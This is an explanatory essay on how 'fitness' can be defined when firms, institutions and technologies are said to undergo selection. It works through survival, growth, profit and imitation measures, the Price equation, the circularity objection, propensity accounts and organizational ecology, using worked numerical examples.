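# Defining fitness for firms, institutions and technologies

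## What does "fitness" mean when firms, institutions and technologies are said to compete?

A selection explanation accounts for change in a population by pointing to members that did better than others. An economist might say that chain stores displaced corner shops because they suited the market better, a historian that states with regular tax collection crowded out states without it, and an engineer that one design beat its rivals on merit. Each explanation relies on the word "fitter" or a near synonym. Fitness here means whatever quantity the speaker uses to judge which competing entity or trait does better, and writers on social change use at least four such quantities. They may call a firm fitter because it lasts longer, grows faster or earns more, or because others copy what it does.

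Explanation by natural selection comes from Darwin, but the slogan "survival of the fittest" goes back to Herbert Spencer in 1864, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. Walter Bagehot, William James and Thorstein Veblen soon extended the idea to minds, morals and societies. In economics the usual reference point is Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which likened a firm's routines, its repeatable ways of doing things, to genes. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) argue in *The Firm as an Interactor* that the likeness is more than a metaphor, because any system with variation, inheritance and selection evolves by the same general principles, whether or not it contains DNA. They grant that these principles explain little on their own. Researchers must also specify the mechanisms for each case and, less obviously, the measure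 of success.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The most quoted short form of the argument comes from the geneticist Lewontin (1970), who listed three principles in *The Units of Selection*. Members of a population differ from one another, different kinds of member survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to later generations. While all three principles hold, the population changes.

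The listed conditions do not require a specific mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin remarked that cultural inheritance would do as well as genes. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one of them divides faster. When applied to society, the conditions are called variation, retention and differential fitness. "Retention" suits firms and laws better than "heredity" because a firm can keep a trait from one year to the next without having offspring.

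The 1970 wording needs one correction because, taken literally, it requires fitness itself to pass from parent to offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this requirement is too strong. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average even if height then makes no difference to anyone's success. The wording should therefore require the trait to be passed on, as Lewontin's own later version does.

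A deeper problem with differential fitness is that it doesn't specify which quantity has to differ. Even "survive and reproduce" names two, and types can differ in one but not the other. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which nobody reproduces and one type dies off faster because it resists disease badly, so the mix of types changes. This culling counts as a difference in fitness under Lewontin's 1970 wording, which mentions survival, but not under his later wording, which counts offspring. Godfrey-Smith leans towards treating culling as part of natural selection but not the whole of it, though he thinks the exact border is a matter of decision. The case is marginal in biology but close to standard in the study of industry, since firms rarely have offspring in any plain sense and a trade may improve simply because its weaker firms close.

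The period over which offspring are counted also matters. Suppose each individual reproduces once, by splitting into two, but type A takes one day to do so and type B takes two. Both types leave two offspring per individual, but A leaves more per day. Starting from one of each, there are sixteen As and four Bs after four days. Variation from year to year has a similar effect. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, one organism leaves two offspring every year while another alternates between one and three. Both average two a year, but over any two years the first line multiplies by four and the second by only three.

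Fitness also depends on the population in which the comparison is made. Lewontin describes a mutation in the mould *Aspergillus* that affects particles in the cell outside the nucleus. Mutant particles crowd out the normal ones inside a mixed cell, but a mould with only mutant particles dies. The mutant is therefore fitter among particles but less fit among moulds. A sales practice that spreads from branch to branch inside a bank and then ruins the bank would follow the same pattern. Anyone who calls the practice "fit" has to say whether they are comparing it with other practices in the bank or with what other banks do.

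"The fitter firms spread" makes no definite claim until someone specifies what to count, over what period and among which firms. Choosing the measure afterwards, to match whatever happened to increase, invites the old charge that "the fittest survive" means only that survivors survive.

### Routines and the firms that carry them

The bank example depends on a distinction that biologists and philosophers draw between replicators and interactors. A replicator is the thing that gets copied, such as a gene. The philosopher David Hull proposed the term "interactor", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes as the entity that meets its environment directly, as a cohesive whole, in such a way that some replicators end up with more copies than others. In the simplest biological case, the interactor is an organism, such as a hare, whose success in escaping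 foxes affects how many copies of its genes are passed on.

Hodgson and Knudsen apply this to business by treating routines as the replicators and the firm as the interactor. They define a routine as a disposition of an organized group to respond to cues with a sequence of linked actions. Because a routine is a disposition, a firm that closes for the weekend still has its routines, although nobody is performing them. Copies reach other firms when employees change jobs, consultants carry a practice from client to client, or a state or an employers' association sets a rule. A firm also copies its own routines, for instance when it builds a second plant and runs it like the first.

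To decide what counts as an interactor, Hodgson and Knudsen use the probability p(i, j) that entity i expires if entity j expires, in a given environment. Write f for the firm, r for any of its routines, x for any replicator or interactor that is not one of the firm's components, and ε for a small positive number. Their conditions are then:

1. p(r, f) ≥ 1 − ε. If the firm goes, its routines almost certainly go with it.
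2. Each routine is part of the firm's structure and deals with the outside world through the firm.
3. p(x, f) < ε and p(f, x) < ε. Outsiders very probably outlive the firm, and the firm very probably outlives any one of them.
4. The firm's properties determine the expected number of successors its routines will have in that environment.

They offer these as necessary conditions and leave open whether they are sufficient. An employee's personal habits do not count as components of the firm, because she takes them with her to the next job. A team inside the firm is usually not an interactor in its own right, because it dissolves when the firm does.

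Condition 1 of this scheme concerns the firm's own working version of a routine. Copies that rivals have already made are components of the rivals, so a firm can die while the routine it was best at flourishes elsewhere. Hodgson and Knudsen think real firms meet condition 4 because rivals copy the routines of the more profitable firms, and the more profitable firms expand by copying their own. They present this as a plain reading of the historical record and give no figures to support it. They also treat profit, growth and imitation as if they rose and fell together. The choice of a measure of fitness hardly matters when they do, but it matters a good deal when a firm grows at a loss, or earns well and stays small.

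Not everyone thinks the vocabulary is necessary. Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution by natural selection can happen without replicators, because it needs only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. This weaker requirement helps in social cases, where one organization rarely copies another's practice exactly. The distinction is still useful because it makes researchers specify whether they are counting the success of the firm or of the routine, and whichever they count is the bearer of fitness.

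### Four candidate measures

The simplest measure is survival, meaning whether the firm still exists at the end of some period or how long it has lasted. George Price, whose equation appears below, called this kind of sorting subset selection, in which what remains is a part of what was there before. Hodgson and Knudsen compare it to choosing apples from a fruit stall. In biology, Frédéric Bouchard has defended a similar measure, by which the fitter lineage is the one more likely to persist for a given time.

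Growth can be measured in sales, staff or capital, but writers who want a measure of competition generally prefer market share. In *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014) calculate a firm's relative fitness by dividing its market share in a later census of the industry by its share in an earlier one. The industry average, weighted by earlier share, is exactly 1, so a figure above 1 means that the firm grew faster than the industry as a whole. The fittest firm is the one that grew fastest. The biologist Leigh Van Valen made a comparable proposal for ecological communities, replacing expected reproduction with expected expansion.

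Profit, the economist's own candidate for fitness, can mean margin on sales, return on capital or total earnings. Unlike the other measures, it is not a number of survivors, units of share or copies, and it can be negative. Using profit as fitness therefore requires a further rule that turns earnings into a larger presence in the market, such as that firms reinvest what they earn. But Holm and colleagues point out that profits and investment decisions need not match.

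Being copied is the closest of the four to having offspring. Hodgson and Knudsen call this successor selection, in which the later population contains new entities that owe their character to earlier ones. It applies most naturally to routines, because firms copy another firm's method of scheduling or accounting without copying the whole firm.

The same choices arise outside business. We can measure a constitution's fitness by how long it has lasted or how many countries have borrowed from it, and the fitness of the state that wrote it by wealth or territory. A machine design can have any combination of many users, a long life, a profitable maker and many imitators.

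Each measure can also describe either realized or expected fitness. Realized fitness is the success an entity has had. Expected fitness is the success it tends to have in a given environment. Bad luck may prevent that success, just as a healthy animal may die without offspring. The comparison that follows uses realized fitness.

### Three firms, ranked four ways

In a hypothetical market, three firms are observed over five years. Firm A's share of sales falls from 50% to 40%, and it earns a margin of 3%. Firm B's share rises from 20% to 60%, but it loses money throughout, with a margin of −8%. Firm C starts with 30% and earns a margin of 12%. A and B both adopt C's method of scheduling work before C's owner retires and winds the firm up, paying every creditor in full.

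| Measure | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival to the end of year five | yes | yes | no | A and B level, then C |
| Closing share divided by opening share | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Profit margin | 3% | −8% | 12% | C, A, B |
| Rivals that adopted its method | 0 | 0 | 2 | C, then A and B level |

Ranking the firms by growth gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by profit, and the same is true of survival and copying. C comes last on two measures and first on the other two. A is the only firm that both survives and makes money, yet it does not come first outright on any measure.

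Small changes in when and how the firms are counted also change the results. A census taken one month before the owner's retirement would find all three firms trading and no difference in survival. If the market is worth 100 a year, C earns 3.6 at its opening share and A earns 1.5, but by the end C earns nothing and A leads with 1.2, so the winner on total profit depends on the date. Now suppose C's owner had sold the business to B instead of closing it. Hodgson and Knudsen see a case for not treating a takeover as the death of the firm, because much of its organization may survive inside the buyer. Counted that way, all three firms survive. B's growth also looks more modest, because B and C together held 50% of the market at the start and 60% at the end, a ratio of 1.2 instead of the 3.0 in the table.

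### The Price equation

Price published a general way of keeping such accounts in 1970. Let z be some trait that each member of a population has to a measurable degree, and let w be its relative fitness, so that w averages 1. In the form that Godfrey-Smith gives, with the weighting written out, the change in the population's average z is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

The left-hand side is the average trait after selection minus the average before. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait, and loosely describes which members gained ground. It is positive when members with more of the trait tend to be fitter, negative when they tend to be less fit, and zero when there is no overall tendency. E(w × Δz) is the average change within members, with each member's change, Δz, multiplied by its fitness so that the changes of fitter members count for more.

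The three firms provide a worked example. Let z be profit margin and let w be closing share divided by opening share, with each firm weighted by its opening share. The average margin is 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × (−8) + 0.3 × 12, or 3.5%, at the start and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−8), or −3.6%, at the end. The average falls by 7.1 percentage points although no firm's margin changes, so the second term is zero and the covariance term accounts for the whole fall. If B had raised its margin from −8% to −3%, the second term would have been 0.2 × 3.0 × 5, or 3 points, and the average would have fallen by only 4.1 points.

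The equation works with any definition of w. If w counts only survival, so that A and B score equally and C scores zero, the average margin falls by 3.6 points instead of 7.1. The choice of members also matters. If the members are firms, A and B adopting C's method counts as change within A and B and belongs to the second term, even though someone studying the method itself would say that it spread.

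Even the division into two terms is partly a convention. Of the 3 points that B's improvement would contribute, 1 reflects B's opening size and 2 reflect the tripling of its share. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers to move those 2 points, which combine growth with improvement, into the first term, so that the second does not depend on fitness. Godfrey-Smith replies that the first term then depends partly on inheritance, and that neither arrangement is better in principle.

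Godfrey-Smith also gives reasons not to rely on the covariance to show whether a trait affects fitness. The covariance can be zero while fitness differs systematically, as when medium-sized members do best and both extremes do badly. It can also be large by accident, or because the trait accompanies another one that causes the differences in fitness. He says a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in the trait help cause differences in reproduction. Firm C shows why someone might want a similar rule for markets. It closed because its owner retired, but its exit alone accounts for 3.6 of the 7.1 points, and the Price equation counts them as selection against high margins.

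## Is it circular to say that the fittest survive?

Firm C in the last example closed because its owner retired. Suppose someone explains the closure by saying that C was less fit than its rivals. If "less fit" only means that C closed and they did not, the explanation repeats the fact it was supposed to explain. Critics have long pressed this charge against selection explanations, and as an argument it takes three lines:

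1. Firm A outlasted firm C because A was fitter than C.
2. "A was fitter than C" means that A outlasted C.
3. Therefore A outlasted C because A outlasted C.

Line 3 has two separate problems, and some replies deal with only one. First, it names no cause, because nothing causes itself. Pence and Ramsey (2013) state this problem in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*: if fitness consists of actual outcomes, it cannot causally explain them. Second, no observation could count against the general claim that fitter firms outlast less fit ones, because whichever firm lasted would be the fitter by definition. Biologists have sometimes invited the charge of circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those most effective in leaving gametes (eggs or sperm) to the next generation.

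The circularity objection also applies when fitness is defined as growth, profit or copying instead of survival. If fitness just means growth, "These firms grew because they were fitter" explains nothing. But the objection holds only when the same quantity both defines fitness and is the outcome to be explained. "The more profitable firms lasted longer" relates two quantities, profit and survival, and a firm can have either without the other. A claim like the economist Armen Alchian's, that competition keeps the firms with positive profits, may therefore be false, but it isn't circular as stated.

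### Memes and valuable resources

Critics of cultural evolution usually direct the charge of circularity at memes, Richard Dawkins's name for units of culture, such as tunes, that spread from mind to mind. The biologist David Sloan Wilson asked in 1999 what we gain by calling the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony a powerful meme. If the notes are powerful only because they are common, he wrote, "we have achieved no insight". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci argues similarly in *The Trouble with Cultural Evolution*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, that saying selection favoured one meme over another just restates that one is popular and the other is not, unless someone can also explain how the selection works.

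In *Testing memes*, Blackmore defends the study of memes but accepts Wilson's objection. She defines a melody's fitness as its ability to be copied, stored and played more often than other melodies, and she thinks researchers can measure this ability without counting how common the melody already is. She and two colleagues tried to do so by giving children aged four to eight a set of four keys, each of which played the opening notes of a famous symphony, and letting them press the keys until they got bored. The team predicted that the children would play the Beethoven most often, even if they did not like it best. The design would have answered Wilson, because children who had never heard the tunes could show their appeal without being influenced by their fame. The experiment failed because the team could not find children who were old enough for the task and new to the music. One five-year-old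 said he knew all the tunes from *Peter and the Wolf*. The same problem will arise with most things successful enough for anyone to want to explain them, because they are already well known.

Management scholars have argued for longer about the resource-based view, which traces a firm's lasting advantage over its rivals to resources that are valuable, rare and hard to imitate. Jay Barney published an influential version in 1991. Priem and Butler (2001), in *Is the resource-based view a useful perspective for strategic management research?*, objected to its imprecise definitions and argued that its central claim was true by definition. They substituted the theory's own definitions into the claim. In a simplified version, if "valuable" means "enables a firm to do better than its rivals" and "advantage" means "doing better than rivals", the claim becomes that resources which enable a firm to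 do better than its rivals enable it to do better than its rivals.

Barney rejected the charge, and Priem and Butler (2001), in *Tautology in the resource-based view*, reaffirmed it. Both sides agreed that the value of a resource depends on something outside the theory, which suggests a way to avoid circularity. If the value of a patent depends on what customers will pay for the product, a researcher can estimate that value by studying customers and then check whether patent holders do better. The argument is circular only when the researcher infers the value from the holder's results.

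The dispute continues. Kraaijenbrink, Spender and Groen (2010), in *The resource-based view*, sorted the criticisms of the theory into eight kinds and judged that it could withstand five of them if its users specify its variables and boundaries adequately. They thought the other three harder to dismiss. Barney returned to the question of tautology in a later article with Ketchen, *Resource-Based Theory and the Value Creation Framework*. Lieberman (2023) argues that the field should stop treating "competitive advantage", the outcome the theory is meant to explain, as a central concept, because after forty years it is still ambiguous and scholars can define it in several ways. Having several definitions makes circular reasoning easier, because a writer can choose the one under which the favoured resource was bound to succeed.

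### Fitness as a disposition

The best-known reply is that line 2 is false. Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed that fitness is a propensity, meaning a disposition to have offspring with certain probabilities. This is the expected fitness described in the previous section. Pence and Ramsey compare it to the sturdiness of a glass. Sturdier glasses tend to break less often, but a sturdy glass may break on its first day while a fragile one survives in a cupboard. So "sturdier" doesn't mean "lasted longer", though sturdiness helps explain why most sturdy glasses last.

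Brandon stated the corresponding principle for organisms. If a is better adapted than b in environment E, then a will probably have more offspring sufficiently like itself than b will. To put a number on adaptedness, he used the expected number of offspring:

A(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) × Qᵢ

Here O is the organism, each Qᵢ is a number of offspring it might have in environment E, and P(Qᵢ) is the probability that it has that number. An organism that is equally likely to leave no offspring or four has an adaptedness of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, even if it ends up leaving none.

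The reply breaks the argument because line 3 no longer follows. A could have been fitter than C and still have closed first. The definition of the propensity still mentions its effect, reproduction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this doesn't make explanations by fitness empty, since nobody calls explanations by magnetism empty even though we define "magnetic" partly by the attraction of iron filings.

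The propensity view gives us no way of knowing which firm had the better chances. Molière's doctor explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a power of making them sleep. This explains very little, though it isn't strictly a tautology, since the patient might have fallen asleep for some other reason. Saying that a firm survived because it had a high propensity to survive is no better if its survival is our only evidence of the propensity.

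In *Philosophy of Biology*, Sober (2000) describes two sources of evidence about fitness. One is survival rates, which are evidence of fitness but don't define it. The other is the organism's make-up, just as a chemist who knows what a lump is made of can tell that it will dissolve without putting it in water. If we know that predators hunt zebras, we can guess that faster zebras are fitter. Bernard Kettlewell used both sources in his study of the peppered moth. He tried to measure whether dark moths died at a higher rate than light ones, and he also manipulated their surroundings to see which moths were more vulnerable on which trees. He concluded that dark moths were fitter in polluted areas and light moths elsewhere, because predators had more trouble seeing a moth that matched its tree. Sober doesn't claim that the study was flawless, but it is a useful example because it explains fitness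 by colour and predation, and a critic can check both without knowing which kind of moth became common.

### Why average success is not enough

Brandon's own later example shows that the expected number of offspring can't be the whole of fitness. The previous section introduced two organisms, one that leaves two offspring every year and another that alternates between one and three. Suppose that all their descendants breed on the same pattern and that we count only the newest generation. Both lines average two offspring a year, so the formula above ranks them level. After ten generations the steady line has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, members and the alternating line has 1⁵ × 3⁵, or 243. (The Stanford Encyclopedia prints 512 for the steady line, which is one doubling short.)

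The gap arises because growth multiplies. In a poor year the alternating line fails to enlarge the base from which it grows in the next good one. The figure that governs its progress is the geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would lead to the same final size, and for factors of 1 and 3 this is √(1 × 3), or about 1.73. Pence and Ramsey give a standard expansion that relates the two kinds of average. Its first terms are:

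ln G ≈ ln m − v / (2m²)

G is the geometric mean, m the ordinary mean and v the variance. With m = 2 and v = 1, the variance lowers ln G by 0.125, so G is about 1.76, close to the exact value. The calculation assumes that all members of the alternating line have their poor years at the same time. If each member drew one or three offspring independently, good and bad draws would nearly cancel in a large line, which would roughly double every year like its rival.

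If fitness is average offspring number, the two organisms in the example are equally fit, yet the steady one's descendants swamp the other's. A defender may be tempted to say that the steady organism was really fitter, but if the only reason for saying so is that its descendants won, the defender has returned to line 2 of the argument. In 1990 Brandon subtracted a correction, f(E, σ²), from the average, where f stands for some function of the variance and its pattern. He called it a dummy function because nobody can specify it until the details of the case are known.

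A definition of fitness would need to correct for more than variance. A mutation in some fruit flies leaves the number of offspring unchanged but makes all of them sterile, and in other species the sterility appears only dozens of generations later. The timing of reproduction matters too, as the one-day and two-day dividers in the previous section showed. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that the list of corrections probably has no end, because competitors can develop a counter-strategy to every way of reproducing more. A definition whose users fill in the corrections after seeing the result can easily become circular in practice, even though it isn't logically circular.

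### Fitness over the long run

Pence and Ramsey argue that these examples count against the formula but not against the idea that fitness is a disposition. They propose a different formula:

F = exp( lim (t→∞) (1/t) ∫ Pr(ω) × ln φ(ω, t) dω )

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Each ω is one possible history of an organism's descendants, and φ(ω, t) is how many there are at time t in that history. The logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition. The integral averages the result over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities, Pr(ω). Dividing by t gives the average logarithmic growth per unit of time, and letting t increase without limit avoids favoring any particular generation. Finally, exp converts this rate back into an ordinary growth factor.

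For the steady organism, φ is 2ᵗ, so ln φ divided by t is ln 2 and F is 2. The alternating organism has 3 to the power t/2 descendants after an even number of years, so its F is √3. The ranking now agrees with the outcome, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the outcome. The formula also distinguishes an organism certain to leave one offspring from one with an even chance of leaving none or two. Both average one, but the second organism's line is almost sure to die out eventually.

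Brandon left part of his definition unspecified, whereas the new formula comes with conditions under which simpler measures will do. If nothing important happens beyond one generation, the formula reduces approximately to a geometric mean. If the variance is also negligible, it reduces approximately to Brandon's average. Mathematical biologists had already arrived at an equivalent measure for whole populations. Cohen and Heyde used that measure in 1985 to study striped bass in the Potomac River, and according to Pence and Ramsey, it estimated average growth very accurately.

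The formula has considerable limits. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so histories that end in extinction need special handling. Pence and Ramsey assume that there is always some chance of survival, admit that this is biologically unrealistic, and suggest counting a line as extinct when it falls below some small size. They also assume that chance follows a stable pattern over time, that population size does not fluctuate chaotically, and that growth does not depend on crowding. They concede that the formula is therefore not a complete general account, and refer readers to more elaborate mathematics for the excluded cases.

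Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends a version of the propensity view that does not require infinitely many generations. She defines fitness for a particular population and environment over a specified number of generations. Her definition does not give a single value that holds for all time, but it suits cases in which nobody expects present conditions to last. Both the finite and infinite versions need probabilities that the formula does not provide.

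### Fit to the demands of the environment

An older idea takes the word "fit" more literally. In Daniel Dennett's version, the fitter of two organisms is the one whose traits more fully solve the "design problems" that the environment sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the obvious weaknesses of this definition. Nobody can list the problems or say how to add up partial solutions. And if a design problem is just anything that affects the number of descendants, the definition is again based on reproductive success, and the circularity returns.

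The encyclopedia nevertheless gives a strong reason for keeping the idea. Suppose past counts suggest that type a outreproduces type b by seven to three, but the next generation has five of each. Perhaps b was lucky this time, or perhaps a was lucky before and the seven-to-three ratio was wrong. Earlier counts can't settle which, because luck may have affected them too. The regress stops only if we can learn about fitness without counting, and we can do that by studying how the traits work.

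Pigliucci thinks this is how biology escapes the charge of circularity in practice. Fast-swimming fish and mammals have evolved similar body shapes, and hydrodynamics explains why those shapes are better than the alternatives. Such an explanation needs only one demand, one trait and an account of how the trait meets the demand, not a complete list of design problems. The idea fails as a general definition of fitness, but it identifies the kind of evidence that makes a particular claim about fitness useful.

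### Truths of definition in an empirical theory

Sober answers that the charge of circularity confuses part of the theory with the whole. "Survival of the fittest" is not a sentence, so it has to be expanded into one before it can be a tautology. One possible expansion is that the traits we now observe are present because they were the fittest available in ancestral populations. Sober considers this false, and therefore not a tautology, because a trait can also become universal through chance, mutation or migration. Another is that one trait is fitter than another if and only if it brings better odds of surviving or a larger expected number of offspring. This is a definition, but a theory can contain definitions without consisting only of them. Darwin's two main claims, that all life on Earth is related and that natural selection is the principal cause of its diversity, are historical claims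 that no definition could establish.

He also grants that many general models in evolutionary biology are mathematical truths once they are stated carefully. The Hardy–Weinberg law, which derives the frequencies of pairs of genes from the frequencies of single ones, follows from its assumptions just as the probability of two heads follows from the probability of one. Such results can still be surprising and useful. The Price equation from the previous section is also a mathematical truth. It holds for any set of firms, and the empirical work is to find the margins and shares to put into it.

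This defence works better for theories than for individual explanations. Evolutionary economics contains testable claims about industries, but that doesn't make it less circular for a writer to say only that one airline survived because it was fitter. For social explanations, the useful question is usually whether the model's assumptions were true of the case. "If profitable firms reinvest and nothing else affects growth, profitable firms will gain share" is close to a theorem, but whether the firms in a particular trade did reinvest can be checked against the records.

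### Explaining without the word "fitness"

Earlier, in 2006, Roberta Millstein proposed describing selection without the word "fitness". She described selection as a discriminate sampling process in which physical differences between organisms are causally relevant to differences in reproductive success. On this wording, we would say that dark moths did better on sooty trees because birds overlooked them, without adding that the moths were fitter.

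Pence and Ramsey reply that Millstein's wording still relies on fitness without naming it. Every mammal has a unique pattern of hair follicles. If hair affects survival in some species, the pattern does too in a sense, yet we wouldn't say that selection distinguishes every pair of individuals by their follicles. We need to know how much a difference matters, and they argue that a measure of this is a measure of fitness. Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, extend the reply to culture, where scholars also disagree about whether fitness is a usable concept at all. They say that Millstein still uses the concept while avoiding the term.

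The reply is right about measurement. But Millstein's wording has a practical advantage in answering the charge of circularity, because anyone who uses it has to say which difference caused the outcome. It also fits the view of some philosophers, including Mohan Matthen and André Ariew, that fitness as biologists calculate it measures change and doesn't cause it. Sober takes a middle position in *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is*, arguing that a trait's fitness is not itself a causal power but that variation in fitness within a population does promote change. An explanation of a firm's success can avoid this dispute by naming the practice that lowered its costs or kept its customers, and using "fitter" only to summarize the effect.

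### Firms are few and their markets change

The propensity view gives "fitter" a sensible meaning for firms, but estimating a firm's prospects is much harder than in biology. One reason is that many industries have few firms, which leaves more room for chance. Sober notes that ten tosses of a fair coin have a good chance of falling outside the range of four to six heads, while 100,000 tosses have almost no chance of falling outside 40,000 to 60,000. Suppose three firms with some practice each have an 80% chance of surviving five years, three firms without it each have a 60% chance, and their fates are independent. The firms with the practice will have more survivors only 54% of the time, the two groups will tie 30% of the time, and the firms without it will have more survivors 15% of the time. With 300 firms in each group, the firms with the practice would almost certainly have more survivors.

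Real firms' fates aren't independent either, because a recession or a new tax affects many of them at once. The lesson of Brandon's two organisms also applies to a firm that reinvests everything it has. If its capital grows by 50% in good years and shrinks by 40% in bad ones, and good and bad years alternate, its average growth is 5% a year. But 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9, so it loses a tenth of its capital every two years and has 59% of it left after ten. A rival that grows by a steady 2% a year has 122% of its original capital by then. If a firm's fitness is defined as its average growth, the shrinking firm counts as the fitter of the two.

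Pence and Ramsey's formula handles that case but is hard to apply more widely. It assumes a stable pattern of chance, whereas new technologies, laws and competitors in a market don't follow the old pattern. It also excludes crowding, which gives a fourth bakery on a street worse prospects than the first even if it bakes equally well. Millstein's version, which specifies an environment and a period, is the better model for firms. Even then, an analyst can estimate a firm's chance of surviving only by grouping it with similar firms, and the estimate depends on which similarities the analyst counts. Daniel Nettle observes in *Hanging on to the Edges* that social science journals are not full of empirical calculations of cultural fitness.

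Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman explain in *Invariance and Symmetry in Evolutionary Dynamics* that expected fitness can't be calculated from a scale that records only order. Suppose we rank closure, survival and dominance as 0, 1 and 2. A firm certain to survive has an expected score of 1, and so does a firm with an even chance of closing or dominating. If we relabel dominance as 10, the order stays the same, but the second firm's expected score rises to 5. Scores such as "weak, sound, excellent" therefore can't serve as propensities until someone specifies how much better each grade is than the last.

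### A test for claims about firms

Since outcomes alone reveal so little about a handful of firms, a selection claim has to draw its support from elsewhere. The replies above suggest three requirements, to apply once the writer has chosen a measure of success and a period:

1. **Name the trait independently of the outcome.** Someone who doesn't know which firms succeeded must be able to tell which ones had it.
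2. **Give the mechanism.** The claim must say how the trait affects success in the market concerned.
3. **Predict other cases.** The claim must hold for firms that played no part in picking out the trait.

Wilson demanded independent naming of memes, and Priem and Butler found it missing from "valuable" resources. The mechanism plays the same role as hydrodynamics in Pigliucci's example and stops the regress from one census to the one before. Prediction guards against a subtler error, since a trait can be measurable and still have been chosen in hindsight. If an analyst compares three survivors with three failures on a hundred yes-or-no traits, all irrelevant and as random as coin tosses, the chance that at least one trait belongs to every survivor and to no failure is about 79%. Levitas and Chi (2002), in *Rethinking Rouse and Daellenbach's Rethinking*, similarly distinguish isolating possible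 sources of a firm's advantage from testing them. They argue that a five-step method proposed by two other scholars can improve our understanding only of potential sources.

The claim that certain consultancies survived a recession because they were more adaptable is circular if the writer infers their adaptability from their survival. Nobody could have identified the adaptable firms beforehand, and the claim doesn't explain how adaptability helped them survive. It would also fit the next recession whatever happened, because the firms that survived would again be called adaptable. The writer could repair the claim, and make it possible to disprove, by defining adaptable firms as those where at least half the staff had worked in more than one line of business before the recession began. Personnel records would show which firms qualified, and the writer could argue that these firms were able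 to move people to whatever work remained.

A hypothetical claim about restaurants meets all three requirements. The claim is that, in one city, restaurants that began a long closure with at least three months' rent and wages in the bank were more likely to be trading two years later, because they could pay their landlords and staff while they had no sales. Bank statements from before the closure show which restaurants had this trait. The mechanism also yields predictions for a second city whose records nobody has yet examined: well-funded restaurants should survive more often there too, but by a smaller margin where landlords waived the rent. If careful management is what saves restaurants, and cash merely accompanies it, waiving the rent should narrow the gap much less. The claim would fail if well-funded restaurants in the second city went out of business sooner than the rest, which could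 happen if owners with money in the bank prefer to close and keep it.

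## Is a firm that lasts longer a fitter firm?

The restaurant claim in the previous section was about survival, which is the natural measure of success to start with. Anyone can check whether an organization still exists, and the measure applies to a bakery, a newspaper or a trade union, whose profits can't sensibly be compared.

### Why reliable organizations should last

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman built a research programme on this measure. Organizational ecology, as they called it, studies a population of organizations through its founding and death rates. *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) offered it as an alternative to the prevailing view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. Hannan and Freeman thought strong pressures hold an organization's structure in place, so an industry changes mainly because some organizations die and different ones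 replace them. In terms of the Price equation, they expected differences in fitness to account for most of the change, and change within the members for little.

In a second paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they argued that selection itself produces this rigidity. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organizations that are reliable, meaning that they deliver the same quality each time, and accountable, meaning that they can show how they used their resources and why they made their decisions. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) give the example of a health care provider that can show its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. An organization can be reliable and accountable only if its structure stays much the same from day to day. It achieves this by formalizing its goals and standardizing its routines, which also makes it harder to change. If reliable and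 accountable organizations die less often, the survivors will tend to be the ones that change least.

Hannan and Freeman called a structure inert when it reorganizes more slowly than its environment shifts, so an inert organization can still change. They applied the claim to core features such as an organization's stated goals, forms of authority and main technology. Changing one of these is dangerous because it disrupts the routines that made the organization reliable. One change also tends to require others, and reorganizing takes time that staff would otherwise spend on their ordinary work.

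Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, later turned the argument into a theorem that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, one that no new organizations enter. The effect is stronger when organizations have intricate designs and when their members cannot easily see how the parts connect.

This use of survival isn't circular, because researchers can measure how standardized an organization's routines are without knowing whether it later closed. But on this account, a fit organization is dependable and resists change, and it doesn't have to be low-cost, inventive or large.

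### Persistence without offspring

Some philosophers and biologists prefer survival for a more general reason. Many things that seem to evolve do not have offspring in any clear sense. One of Frédéric Bouchard's examples is the quaking aspen, whose trunks can number in the thousands and still share one root system. A new trunk is more of the same plant, so counting a grove's offspring makes little sense, but we can ask how likely the grove is to last another century. Bouchard therefore defines fitness as differential persistence. This definition suits firms because they open branches more often than they produce new firms.

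Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, takes up a more extreme case, James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which treats life and its surroundings on Earth as a single self-regulating system. Gaia does not reproduce, so Lewontin's conditions exclude it. Doolittle argues that the hypothesis would make sense to Darwinians if those conditions covered differences in persistence as well as in reproduction. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (2025) explains the mechanism he has in mind, using an imagined population of things that could live forever, never reproduce and do not compete for space. Occasionally one of them acquires a change that makes it more likely to last. Those without such changes disappear sooner, so the changed ones make up a growing share of what is left.

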